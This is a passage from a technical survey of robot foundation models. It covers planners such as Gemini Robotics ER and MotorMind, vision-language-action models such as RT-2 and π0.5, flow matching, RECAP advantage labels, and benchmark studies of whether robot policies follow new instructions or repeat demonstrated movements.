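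Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 could still judge a step wrongly, so its successors have concentrated on following the robot's progress. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner, released in July 2026, that watches continuous video and works out the next step while the robot is still moving. It is right 57.4% of the time when asked which fifth of a task a video frame belongs to, and 91.3% of the time when asked to find the moment at which something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its average error in finding that moment is 0.96 seconds, which matters little when folding clothes but could make the robot overfill a cup.

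Hansen and Xu tested the new planner with an action model on a real robot, with one in simulation, and with a person operating the robot remotely. The test with a human operator shows the planner's own performance best, because it largely removes the executor's errors. The planner beat its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three settings. Google DeepMind has continued to release executors separately. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest vision-language-action model in November.

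### A planner that also chooses the movements

SayCan's language model had a limited job because the skills handled the motion. In *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), the model has to do much more. The system has no library of skills and no trained action model. A general vision-language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, chooses movements such as "move forward by 12.20mm", and ordinary control software carries them out.

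The same model fills five roles with no extra training. The Planner divides the task into subgoals, and the Executor proposes a few movements at a time. While the robot moves, the Monitor checks new images and can cancel the remaining movements if, for example, the robot has grasped the wrong object. The Verifier decides whether the subgoal has been achieved. The Memory summarises past attempts for the Planner and the Verifier. The software also reports how far the arm actually moved and whether the gripper is holding anything, which gives the model evidence of whether a movement worked.

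Li and colleagues tested MotorMind on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in original and changed versions. MotorMind reached 66.7% on the originals and 53.8% on the changed versions, compared with 13.3% and 19.2% for the best earlier method without training on these tasks. The table compares MotorMind with π0.5, a vision-language-action model fine-tuned on the original tasks.

| | Original tasks | Instruction reworded | Objects changed | Positions changed | Task changed | Time per original task |
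|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 23.3% | 5.9 seconds |
| MotorMind | 66.7% | 58.3% | 46.7% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 223.4 seconds |

The trained policy is far better and nearly 40 times as fast on tasks close to its training data. MotorMind does better when the positions or the task change, because it doesn't rely on learned movements. Without fine-tuning, π0.5 scored 0% throughout.

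On a real arm, MotorMind put a cube, a toy ear of corn or a battery into a bowl or a box in 95% of attempts. It succeeded in 92% when a person moved or replaced the object partway through, a kind of interference that had nearly always made SayCan fail. But these are short tasks with a single object, while SayCan's robot had to drive around a kitchen.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Success on the original tasks fell from 66.7% to 0% without the Planner, and to 36.7% without the ability to revise the plan. Removing the Verifier lowered it only to 60.0%, a difference of a few attempts that could be chance. SayCan could not revise its plan after something went wrong. Inner Monologue added that ability, and here it accounts for nearly half of the successes.

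Replacing the model with OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 Sol raised success on the original tasks to 83.3%, but each attempt took longer, which is a serious drawback for a robot. In a separate test with 240 questions about robot images, GPT-6 Astra chose the right next action 60% of the time and took 8.7 seconds per question, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was right 36% of the time and took 0.28 seconds. Both scored higher when judging whether a subgoal was complete, at 82.5% and 65%, but the two types of question had different numbers of possible answers, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

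Most of MotorMind's remaining errors came from choosing the wrong object or place in the image. Another major source was declaring a task complete too soon, which was also PaLM's most common mistake on SayCan's long tasks in 2022.

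## Language models that output robot commands

Gato could control a robot arm but seems to have gained little from training on text, while SayCan's language model only ranked skills. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) combine the two approaches. The first of them started from a pretrained model, as SayCan did, and produced robot commands as tokens, as Gato did.

Google DeepMind introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in July 2023 with RT-2. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls RT-2's release the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, made versions of the model from two existing vision-language models, PaLI-X with up to 55 billion parameters and PaLM-E with 12 billion. They added no parameters to either.

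### An image in, eight numbers out

RT-2 controls the robot in a loop:

1. The program gives the model a camera image and asks, in words, what the robot should do to carry out the instruction.
2. The model generates eight numbers, one after another. The program lets it choose only tokens that stand for valid actions, much as SayCan let PaLM score only the labels on its list.
3. Software converts the numbers into a small movement, and the robot makes it.
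4. The camera takes a new image, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished.

Each number except the stop signal stands for one of 256 equal bins, compared with 1,024 in Gato. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so Brohan and colleagues used those. PaLM-E did not, so they gave new meanings to its 256 rarest tokens.

In one of the paper's examples, the instruction is "I'm hungry". The model writes a plan to pick up a chocolate bar, then the string 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. The table shows the string decoded, assuming that the bins run from 0 to 255 and that the middle of the range means no movement.

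| Number | What it controls | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether to stop | Probably "carry on", since every printed example starts with 1 |
| 128 | Hand position, x | Almost no change |
| 124 | Hand position, y | −3% of the largest step |
| 136 | Hand position, z | +7% |
| 121 | Hand rotation about x | −5% |
| 158 | Hand rotation about y | +24% |
| 111 | Hand rotation about z | −13% |
| 255 | Gripper | One end of its range |

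The hand's position barely changes, but it turns noticeably. Here one network does both of SayCan's jobs. The plan replaces PaLM's ranking, and the numbers replace the library of skills. Brohan and colleagues used a few hundred extra training steps to teach a PaLM-E version to write plans. They show examples but give no success rate.

The largest version of RT-2 has about 46 times as many parameters as Gato, too many for a computer on the robot to run. It ran in a data centre and sent the robot one to three commands a second over a network. A version with 5 billion parameters produced about five a second, while Gato sent 20 a second to its robot arm.

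### What the web data added

Brohan and colleagues trained RT-2 on robot recordings and web data together, which is now usually called co-training. One batch might contain a photograph with a question to answer in words and a kitchen image with an instruction to answer in eight numbers. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for the version built on PaLI-X and two thirds for the one built on PaLM-E. People collected the robot data by operating 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months.

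The main baseline was RT-1, a transformer with 35 million parameters that was trained on the same recordings but did not start from a vision-language model. The table gives success rates in percent. The last three columns cover instructions that require knowledge absent from the robot data, such as moving a can to the number 3, choosing a healthy drink, or moving a can to the person with glasses.

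| | Familiar tasks | Unseen objects, easier | Unseen objects, harder | All unseen objects, backgrounds and rooms | Symbols | Reasoning | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 92 | 31 | 43 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| RT-2 from PaLI-X (55 billion) | 91 | 70 | 62 | 62 | 82 | 46 | 53 |
| RT-2 from PaLM-E (12 billion) | 93 | 84 | 76 | 62 | 36 | 43 | 43 |

On familiar tasks, the web data made no difference. With unseen objects, which included an egg separator and a chew toy, RT-2 did much better than RT-1. Size alone can't explain the improvement, because a 5-billion-parameter PaLI-X that started from random weights averaged only 9% in unseen conditions, well below the far smaller RT-1. Better initialisation could explain the results when random symbols replaced Wikipedia, but it can't explain all of the improvement here. A network can't find the number 3 on a table unless its training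 data included examples of what a 3 looks like, and the robot recordings had none. The PaLM-E result is slightly weaker evidence that the web data helped, because that model had already been trained on robot images similar to some of the test scenes, though not on commands.

Keeping the web data in the mixture during robot training mattered less than starting from a pretrained model. It raised the average success rate in unseen conditions from 52% to 63% for the model with 55 billion parameters, but only from 42% to 44% for the one with 5 billion. With the web data, the smaller model did better with easier unseen objects but worse against unseen backgrounds.

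The web data let RT-2 use the movements it already had on more objects and in more places, but RT-2 learned no new movements from it. It could not wipe with a towel, use tools or fold cloth, and it was poor at grasping things by the handle. In a separate setup where the robot pushed objects around a table, it went to the right object but let a pen roll off the edge, because its recordings contained only blocks.

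### Why the output changed

RT-2's commands are too coarse for delicate work, and the model generates them too slowly. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains the speed problem. Many robots now receive a chunk of commands covering the next second or so. If every number gets its own token, a robot that takes 50 commands a second, with 18 numbers in each, needs 900 tokens for one second of movement, and the model has to generate them one at a time.

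A compression scheme called FAST lets a model describe a smooth movement with far fewer tokens. It applies the transform used in JPEG images to each joint's path, rounds the results, and merges common combinations into single tokens. Even so, a model that used FAST took about 0.75 seconds to generate one second of movement on a powerful graphics card. In tests at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, that model took twice as long to clear a table as one without this delay.

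The other problem is rounding. If a joint can turn through 180 degrees and its range is divided into 256 bins, neighbouring values are 0.7 degrees apart. That is about 7 millimetres at the end of a 60-centimetre arm, which could be enough to miss a cable socket.

Many later models therefore use flow matching, which starts with random numbers and moves them step by step until they form a plausible chunk of commands. It is closely related to the diffusion policies that Simchowitz and colleagues favoured. In training, the program takes a recorded chunk a and a block of random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them:

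a_τ = (1 − τ) ε + τ a

The mixture ranges from pure noise at τ = 0 to the recorded chunk at τ = 1. The network receives the mixture, τ and the robot's observation, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the commands. To act, the program starts with fresh noise and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction the network predicts.

If a chunk has a single command with a recorded value of 0.8 and the noise is −0.2, the direction is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0. Ten steps of 0.1 then move the number from −0.2 to 0.8. When the robot is running, there is no recorded value, and the network predicts the average direction over all the recordings that could have produced the mixture of noise and command.

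Flow matching works well when demonstrators disagree. Suppose half of them steer left around a cup (−1) and half steer right (+1). A network trained with squared error to predict the command directly, as Decision Transformer is for torques, outputs the average, 0, and the robot hits the cup. With flow matching, starting noise above 0 ends up near +1 and noise below 0 ends up near −1, so the robot passes the cup on one side or the other. Binned tokens also work, since the model can give two bins a high probability and sample one.

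Flow matching also takes less computation to run, because a small module can do the repeated steps. Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) timed this in *From Pixels to Actions*, running their model NEO-VLA on a single graphics card with chunks of 30 commands. The large network ran once per chunk and took 85 milliseconds, while ten steps of the small module took 163 milliseconds.

### π0.5 and what is left of sequence prediction

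Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a Physical Intelligence model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. It works in three stages:

1. The model reads the camera images, the robot's joint positions and a command such as "clean the bedroom". It writes the next subtask as text, for example "pick up pillow".
2. An action expert, a smaller set of weights attached to the main model, reads the main model's internal vectors and turns noise into a chunk of commands in ten steps.
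3. The robot follows the commands at 50 a second, and the model produces the next chunk. It updates the subtask less often than the commands.

In symbols, with o for the observation, ℓ for the user's command, ℓ̂ for the subtask and a for the chunk,

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) × π(a | o, ℓ̂)

The last factor doesn't contain ℓ, so the action expert works from the subtask alone. This keeps SayCan's division between planner and skills, but puts both in one model and doesn't use a fixed list of labels. Black and colleagues also tested a setup closer to SayCan, in which GPT-4 chose subtasks for the same action expert from a list of common ones. GPT-4 did worst of all the planners they tested. The model's own subtasks worked best, slightly ahead of those chosen by a human expert.

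The model writes the subtask by ordinary next-token prediction, but the action expert generates the whole chunk of commands together, without finishing one command before starting the next. In training, though, Black and colleagues first have the model predict every action as a sequence of FAST tokens for 280,000 steps, because it learns faster that way. They add the action expert only for the last 80,000 steps.

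π0.5 reads only the current images and joint positions, rather than a trajectory as Decision Transformer and Gato do. It therefore has no past actions in its context to copy or mistake for evidence, but it also can't remember what it has seen. Black and colleagues report that it has trouble when the robot's arm hides the spill that the robot is supposed to wipe up. The transformer mainly connects words, images and movements, and the policy is trained by behaviour cloning from the current observation.

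π0.5 also gives some of the best evidence on premise 3, that earlier training on other tasks or on text reduces the data a robot needs. Its developers had about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots in about 100 homes, which made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, from web images with captions and questions, and from labelled subtasks. Removing the data from other robots clearly hurt performance on household tasks in mock homes the model had never seen. Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to the same tasks. It did make the robot worse at following instructions about kinds of object missing from the robot data, and worse at choosing subtasks. Practice on other robots seems to have helped with movement, and the web with knowing what to move.

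Physical Intelligence has since built newer models, including π0.7 (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Physical Intelligence*, 2026). It offers its latest models through a paid or hosted service rather than as downloads, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), while π0 and π0.5 are on GitHub. That helps explain why so many studies still use π0.5 as their baseline.

### Forgetting language while learning to move

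Adding an action expert can damage the model it is attached to. Driess and colleagues told a robot running π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of rubbish instead. They think this happened because the action expert starts with random weights, so its errors early in training cause large, unhelpful changes to the pretrained model, which then follows instructions less closely.

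Freezing the pretrained model would prevent this, but in their tests a robot with a frozen model scored 0% at folding shirts and putting items in a drawer. Instead, they stop the action expert's corrections from reaching the main model and train the main model on FAST tokens at the same time, so that it still learns what a robot needs. The action expert learns flow matching from the main model's vectors without changing them. The resulting model follows instructions better than π0, which needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar score at clearing a table. On DROID, a public set of real-robot tasks, its advantage was within the margin of error (0.55 against 0.49, each plus or minus 0.09).

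Freezing the pretrained model can work on some tasks. Fan and colleagues trained only the action expert on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and success rates ranged from 79.5% to 90.9% with three different pretrained models. Training everything gave 90.8% to 95.3%. LIBERO is probably easier than folding a real shirt, and all three models had the same preliminary training on robot recordings.

Another way to protect the language ability is to keep training on images and text, as RT-2 did. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned NEO-VLA with and without this extra data, using robot recordings from tidy scenes in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark, and then tested it in randomised scenes. After training on robot data alone, the model could no longer produce valid text and succeeded 10.7% of the time. With co-training, it succeeded 69.4% of the time, and its scores on five tests of image understanding either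 rose or fell by no more than 1.5 points from the original model's. The comparison includes no score for the robot-only model in tidy scenes, so that model may have learned the tasks badly, rather than only failing to cope with the randomised scenes.

Other studies from the same month found smaller gains or none. *MESA* (2026) tests π0 and π0.5 with and without auxiliary co-training. *RAFT* (2026) compares models on simulated picking and placing; its co-trained model learned to reason about the task and to act in a single training run. All figures in the table are success rates in percent.

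| Model and test | Trained on actions alone | With co-training |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, 5 billion parameters, unseen conditions | 42 | 44 |
| RT-2, 55 billion parameters, unseen conditions | 52 | 63 |
| NEO-VLA, randomised scenes | 10.7 | 69.4 |
| π0 in *MESA*, familiar conditions | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| π0 in *MESA*, new spatial arrangements | 42.2 | 54.4 |
| π0.5 in *MESA*, familiar conditions | 62.8 | 59.0 |
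| π0.5 in *MESA*, new spatial arrangements | 68.6 | 69.2 |
| Picking and placing in *RAFT*, average of five tests | 79.6 | 63.2 |

NEO-VLA's gain is much larger than any other in the table. The results disagree partly because "co-training" can mean training on general questions about photographs or on reasoning about the robot's own task. In the *RAFT* comparison, the co-trained model did worst with unfamiliar objects, at 17.9%, where web knowledge is supposed to help. Teaching the reasoning first and the actions afterwards gave 83.2% on average, so the order of training may matter as much as the data. π0.5 had already trained on web data before these tests, so it may have had less to gain than π0.

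### Labelling actions as good or bad

The models described so far clone their recordings and never see a reward. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, brought reward back with RECAP, the method that the Meituan team used for comparison. They applied it to a successor of π0.5:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or failure. Sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
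2. A separate, smaller vision-language model learns a value function from all the recordings. Each step costs 1 and a failure costs a large extra penalty, so in successful attempts the value is minus the number of steps remaining.
3. The program uses the value function to estimate the advantage of each recorded action, which is how much better things went than expected.
4. The robot model trains on all the recordings, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" placed just before the actions. Human corrections always count as positive.
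5. When the robot works, its input always says "Advantage: positive".

For an action at step t, the estimate looks N steps ahead:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(o at step t + N) − V(o at step t)

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 40 more steps to finish making an espresso, so V is −40. Ten steps later, it predicts 25 more. The advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = 5, which means the robot is 5 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction had been 38 steps, the advantage would have been −8. The label is positive when the advantage exceeds a threshold set for each task.

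Decision Transformer's return-to-go works on a similar principle, and the formula from the section on return conditioning carries over, with "positive" in place of R:

π(a | o, positive) = π_ref(a | o) × P(positive | o, a) / P(positive | o)

Here π_ref is the mixture of people and earlier policies that made the recordings. If the robot drops the coffee at the end of an episode, the return-to-go is low at every earlier step, but the advantage can still be positive for the ten good steps near the start. Asking for a positive advantage is always sensible, so the user also doesn't have to guess an achievable return or reduce it as rewards arrive.

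This can solve the stitching problem in the kitchen example. Suppose 100 episodes go from the window to the counter and deliver the cup, and 100 start at the door, of which 50 reach the counter and none deliver. The counter then has a value of 100/150, or two thirds, and the door has a value of 0. With a threshold of 0, going from the door to the counter gets a positive label, and so does picking up the cup there. A robot that starts at the door and is asked for positive actions would therefore deliver the cup, which it could not do for any requested return. This works only if N is small enough that the estimate uses the counter's value instead of the episode's actual ending.

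Advantage labels protect less reliably against luck, because the estimate uses what happened over the next N steps. Suppose a robot chooses between a sure 0.9 and a gamble that pays 1 one time in ten, and the data contains each choice equally often. The average return is 0.5, so the sure option always gets a positive label and the gamble gets one only when it wins. A policy conditioned on a positive label picks the sure option 10 times out of 11 and averages about 0.83, while Decision Transformer averages 0.1 when asked for a return of 1. But if a positive label required an advantage above 0.45, the sure option would never get one, and the robot would always gamble.

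In the example with 18 wins, the labels mark the same 18 episodes that a request for 1 would select, so the policy again chooses each action half the time. RECAP can correct this by collecting more data. If the robot runs that policy for 100 more episodes, the good action will have 54 wins in total and the bad action 14, and the next policy will choose the good action 79% of the time.

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry. Compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, it more than doubled the number of successes per hour at espresso and at folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. This gain includes the benefit of extra practice. To separate that benefit from the effect of the method, they used the same practice data to train two other reinforcement learning methods on folding T-shirts and shorts. One was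 PPO, a standard method, and the other gave more weight to high-advantage actions, which is close to filtered cloning. Neither improved much on the starting model.

RECAP also fixed a specific fault in the starting model, which often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot folded it properly 97% of the time. With RECAP, people still had to judge every attempt and reset the scene, and the robot explored only through random variation in its own actions and through the operators' corrections.

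## Whether robot models learn the task or repeat a demonstration

Amin and colleagues scored RECAP on tasks the robots had practised, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would do on tasks that differ from the recordings. A cloned policy can succeed by finding the object named in the instruction and working out how to reach it, or by repeating a movement that went with a similar instruction in training, and on familiar tasks the two look the same.

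Suppose a kitchen counter always has a cup on the left, a bowl on the right and a spoon in between. People record 50 demonstrations of "put the cup in the sink" and 50 of "put the bowl in the sink", and train a robot on them. There are three ways to test it:

- The familiar task: the same counter and one of the same two instructions.
- A change that should not alter the action: the tester turns on a lamp, or says "move the cup to the sink".
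- A change that should alter the action: the tester swaps the cup and the bowl, or asks for the spoon.

A robot that reaches left whenever an instruction mentions a cup passes the first two tests, because neither the lamp nor the new wording changes which way it should reach. After the swap, it puts the bowl in the sink. Gato's blue-on-green test also required a new action, but Reed and colleagues first fine-tuned the network on demonstrations of that action.

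### Old movements under new instructions

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran all three kinds of test on two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7. They used the released versions fine-tuned on LIBERO, which has four suites of ten tasks each, and tested them on LIBERO-PRO's altered tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites, with 500 attempts per suite for each kind of test.

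| | Familiar tasks | Instruction reworded | Object looks different | Positions swapped | New object or goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96 | 96 | 87 | 27 | 26 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 93 | 92 | 77 | 1 | 20 |

The scores in the last column come from a corrected version of the benchmark. LIBERO-PRO's released code gave the robot the original instruction but scored it on the new task, so a robot that followed its instruction would have failed. Chen and colleagues fixed this, so their scores aren't comparable with those from the uncorrected code. To check that the new tasks were possible, they also ran a scripted program that knew every object's position. It succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts on the suite where π0.5 scored 11%.

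To see what the robot did when it failed, researchers watched 381 further attempts by π0.5 at altered tasks. It carried out the original task in 52% of them, carried out a different task from the demonstrations in 15%, and mixed pieces of familiar tasks in 1%. It followed the changed task, at least approximately, in 27%, and moved without any coherent plan in 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the attempts and agreed 91% of the time on whether the behaviour was familiar. GR00T-N1.7 followed the changed task in 14% of attempts and repeated familiar behaviour in 73%.

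π0.5 responds to the instruction, at least in the Goal suite. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of an instruction at once there, the robot switched to another demonstrated task in 21 of 30 attempts. If it ignored the instruction, it would nearly always have carried out the original task. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the policy has to use the instruction to tell them apart. In the other suites the scene usually also identifies the task, which probably explains why π0.5 mostly kept to the original task in the Long suite.

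The robot wasn't replaying fixed movements. When the researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres, the robot followed it in 25 of 30 attempts. When they swapped the target with another object, it usually went for the object now in the target's old place. In nine attempts they did both, and each time the robot smoothly tracked the wrong object to its shifted position. It used its cameras to aim, but not to choose the object. Chen and colleagues call this failure instruction-action binding.

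### Replacing what the action expert reads

If the robot picks the wrong task, the internal vectors that π0.5's action expert reads from the main model might already show which one.

Chen and colleagues examined 45 attempts in which the robot had switched to another demonstrated task. Keeping the image the same, they computed the vectors for each of the ten original instructions and found which were closest to the vectors from the altered instruction. In 34 of the 45 attempts, the closest match was the instruction for the task the robot went on to perform. Guessing would be right in four or five attempts, and comparing only the words of the instructions was right in 22.

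They then replaced the vectors at every step while the robot was working, using a set saved from the start of a different task. They did this for 50 pairs of tasks, four times each. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 when the vectors came from the original task. In the same experiment on GR00T-N1.7, the corresponding counts were 121 of 200 and none.

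No robot completed the other task, as expected, since the saved vectors contained an old picture of a different scene. For the same reason, the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the image. A smaller test on π0.5 separated them by changing only the instruction used to produce the vectors. The predicted movement shifted towards the demonstration for the substituted instruction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44, against 0.18 for the other tasks. These experiments show that the instruction influences which movement the robot makes, but they don't show that the network stores demonstrations and looks them up, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does.

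### Two instructions and two objects

The training data may not require the network to do better. The table shows which way the robot should reach on the kitchen counter.

| Instruction | Cup on the left, bowl on the right | Bowl on the left, cup on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cup in the sink | Left | Right |
| Put the bowl in the sink | Right | Left |

The 100 demonstrations cover only the middle column, and two rules fit them perfectly. One is to find the named object and reach for it. The other is to reach left for "cup" and right for "bowl", wherever the objects are. Since both rules fit, the training loss can't favour the first. Recording another 10,000 demonstrations on the same counter wouldn't help, because the rules would agree on all of them.

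The same holds for flow matching, which both π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 use. With ε for the noise, a for the recorded commands and a_τ for the mixture of the two, the network learns the average of a − ε given everything it reads. If all the recordings for an instruction follow nearly the same path, then

E[a − ε | a_τ, τ, o, ℓ] ≈ E[a − ε | a_τ, τ, k(ℓ)]

A robot policy can fit its training recordings almost as well without the observation, by finding the demonstrated instruction most similar to the one it is given and repeating that demonstration. Such a policy could still use the cameras for small adjustments, as π0.5 did when the target moved by 10 centimetres. It also handles rewording well. If the demonstrations cover putting a cup and a bowl in the sink, "move the cup to the sink" is closest to the cup instruction, so the robot moves the cup. But "put the spoon in the sink" has no demonstration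 of its own, so the robot fetches the cup or the bowl.

If people record half of the demonstrations with the cup and bowl swapped, each instruction goes with a left reach half the time and a right reach the other half. A policy that reads only the instruction then has to guess which way to reach, and so does one that looks only at the counter, since either object might be the one to fetch. The policy has to combine the instruction with the layout. It could still memorise the correct reach for each of the four combinations, so a stricter test puts the cup somewhere it never appeared in the demonstrations.

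Chen and colleagues ran this test on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 400 demonstrations of putting one of four objects in a box, either all in one layout or spread over four mirrored layouts. In a third version, each training step included pairs of demonstrations with the same instruction but different movements.

| Successes | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
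| Familiar task | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Instruction reworded | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Positions absent from training | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Two cans swapped | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

The last row shows results for the four-layout models after retraining without the layout that matched the swap. The difference in the last two rows could not have been predicted from the first two. The gain from pairing is less certain than the gain from varied layouts, because the difference between 30 and 35 successes could be due to chance.

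In simulation, Chen and colleagues trained on 25%, 50% and 100% of the LIBERO demonstrations, and at each amount, success on swapped positions and new goals stayed at least 34 points below success on familiar tasks. Further training by reinforcement learning that rewarded success in the familiar scenes changed those scores by less than 4 points. Adding mirrored demonstrations raised success from 36% to 59% with swapped positions, but only from 21% to 28% with new objects and goals.

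The gain was probably smaller because every instruction in the Spatial suite names the same black bowl. After training on mirrored scenes, the robot learned to follow instructions that named a new destination, and its mistaken trips to the old one fell from 29 in 30 to 3 in 30. But when the instruction named another object, it still picked up the bowl, since nothing in the recordings required it to use the object's name.

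The added variety also has to be visible in the images the policy receives. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes front to back, which changed the movement but left the main objects in similar parts of the image. Success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%, probably because the policy received conflicting commands for scenes that looked alike.

### A policy that barely reacts to language

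Changing the instruction can have little effect on a policy because the policy hardly uses the instruction. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, an older and much smaller policy without π0.5's pretraining on web images and text. They trained both on 28 simulated tasks, 16 for one arm and 12 for two, with 100 demonstrations per task, and then changed the scenes and instructions in 19 ways.

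ACT did better when nothing changed. It succeeded in 29.2% of attempts with one arm and 44.5% with two, compared with 21.2% and 12.6% for π0.5. When the instruction was reworded, ACT's success rate fell by less than one point, while π0.5's fell by about 19 points with one arm and 24 with two. These averages leave out tasks with a success rate below 10%, which is how the loss can exceed π0.5's overall average. Morgan and colleagues also give the loss for the two-armed π0.5 as a share of its original success rate, over all tasks:

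| Change to the instruction | Share of success lost by π0.5, two arms |
|---|---|
| Reworded | 63.6% |
| Removed | 72.2% |
| Replaced with one for another task | 87.8% |
| Replaced with random words | 91.2% |

The loss from rewording is a real weakness. The loss from a wrong instruction isn't, because the test still scores the original task and a robot that obeyed the new instruction would fail. ACT's steady score is therefore a bad sign, since it means ACT carried on with the original task whatever the instruction. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores language, which it can probably do because the objects in view usually show which task it is.

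Changes in colour, texture, lighting and camera position hurt ACT more than π0.5. They lowered ACT's score by about 29 points with either one arm or two, and π0.5's by about 8 points with one arm and 10 with two. π0.5's image encoder is about 36 times as large as ACT's and had been trained on a great deal of web data, which probably helped. Randomising the objects' starting positions hurt both models, and in the two-armed tasks π0.5's score fell by 51 points and ACT's by 41.

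### Twelve models and several changes at once

In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 12 models trained on LIBERO, where some models score above 90%, and tested them without further training on 270 new simulated scenarios. The scenarios were designed to test six abilities, such as spatial reasoning and combining several steps. Some used the kinds of task and layout found in LIBERO, and others introduced new ones.

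The models' average success rate was 22.3%, with 32.9% on the scenarios that resembled LIBERO and 7.2% on the others. SimpleVLA-RL scored 8.0%, despite a reported 99.1% on LIBERO itself. The best model was π0.5 with 57.0%, followed by DeepThinkVLA with 33.6%. Size didn't explain the ranking, since π0.5 has about 3 billion parameters and beat five models with 7 to 9 billion.

Spatial reasoning was the weakest ability overall, at 13.0%. The scenarios that test it move the target or the object that the instruction uses as a landmark, much like swapping the cup and the bowl. Nine of the 12 models never succeeded on unfamiliar tasks that combined several steps.

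Xiao and colleagues also scored how much of its original performance each model kept under several disturbances at once, with 100 meaning no loss.

| Disturbances | Average of 12 models | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy movements and a changed starting pose | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| Changed object size, noisy movements, shifted image and moved camera | 8.5 | 17.7 |
| Eight changes, including background, lighting and partly hidden images | 2.9 | 4.9 |

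Xiao and colleagues chose these combinations to be hard. They tested candidates on the two strongest models and kept those that lowered performance most without reducing both models to zero. Ordinary changes may do far less harm. When the researchers varied only the brightness of the diffuse light, the two models kept at least 91.7% of their performance on average.

They then showed that more suitable data can fix some of these failures. They took 27 scenarios in which all 12 models had scored zero, set aside six for testing, and fine-tuned π0.5 on the other 21 and variations on them. Its success rate on the six test scenarios rose by 72.4 points. The gain is large partly because they had selected scenarios on which the model was failing. The result shows that the model could learn these kinds of task from 50 demonstrations per scenario, but not that it could have done them without such data.

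### Training data in which shortcuts fail

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, tried to make repeated movements less useful during training. Their real robot had to put a named object in a named container, on a table with six objects and three containers. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 500 demonstrations, with three additions:

1. They edited the wrist camera's images to add distracting objects, placed so that the recorded movement was still correct.
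2. They used a vision-language model to write more detailed instructions, such as naming the hand, the object's colour and where to grasp it.
3. They added pieces of random and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot had actually done. A failed grasp might supply an example of moving an empty gripper to the left.

The table gives success on 50 layouts absent from training, and two common mistakes measured in separate tests.

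| Training | Success | Went for a distracting object | Lifted the gripper after grasping nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, twice the demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no wrist camera | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| PerturBot | 84% | 20% | 24% |

Testing only whether a robot ignores distractions isn't enough. The robot without a wrist camera ignored the distracting object most often, but when asked to fetch that object, it chose it only 48% of the time, compared with 90% for the PerturBot robot.

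Liu and colleagues built the same idea into a score that needs no robot trials. They edit an input in a way that should leave the action alone, and measure the unwanted change R. They also edit it in a way that should change the action, and measure S, the fraction of the required change that the policy makes. The score is

2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores its input has R = 0 and S = 0, so it scores 0. A policy with S = 0.5 and R = 0.2 scores 0.62. On visual, language and movement edits, PerturBot scored 0.62, 0.57 and 0.53, compared with 0.28, 0.24 and 0.19 for ordinary fine-tuning. Across 36 trained models, the score predicted the two kinds of mistake better than the success rate did, with a rank correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.31.

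The gain in real trials comes from one kind of task on one robot. PerturBot helped less on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. With training only on tidy scenes, it raised success from 46.0% to 58.2% in randomised scenes and from 70.7% to 73.4% in tidy ones.

### Kitchens and bedrooms the robot had never seen

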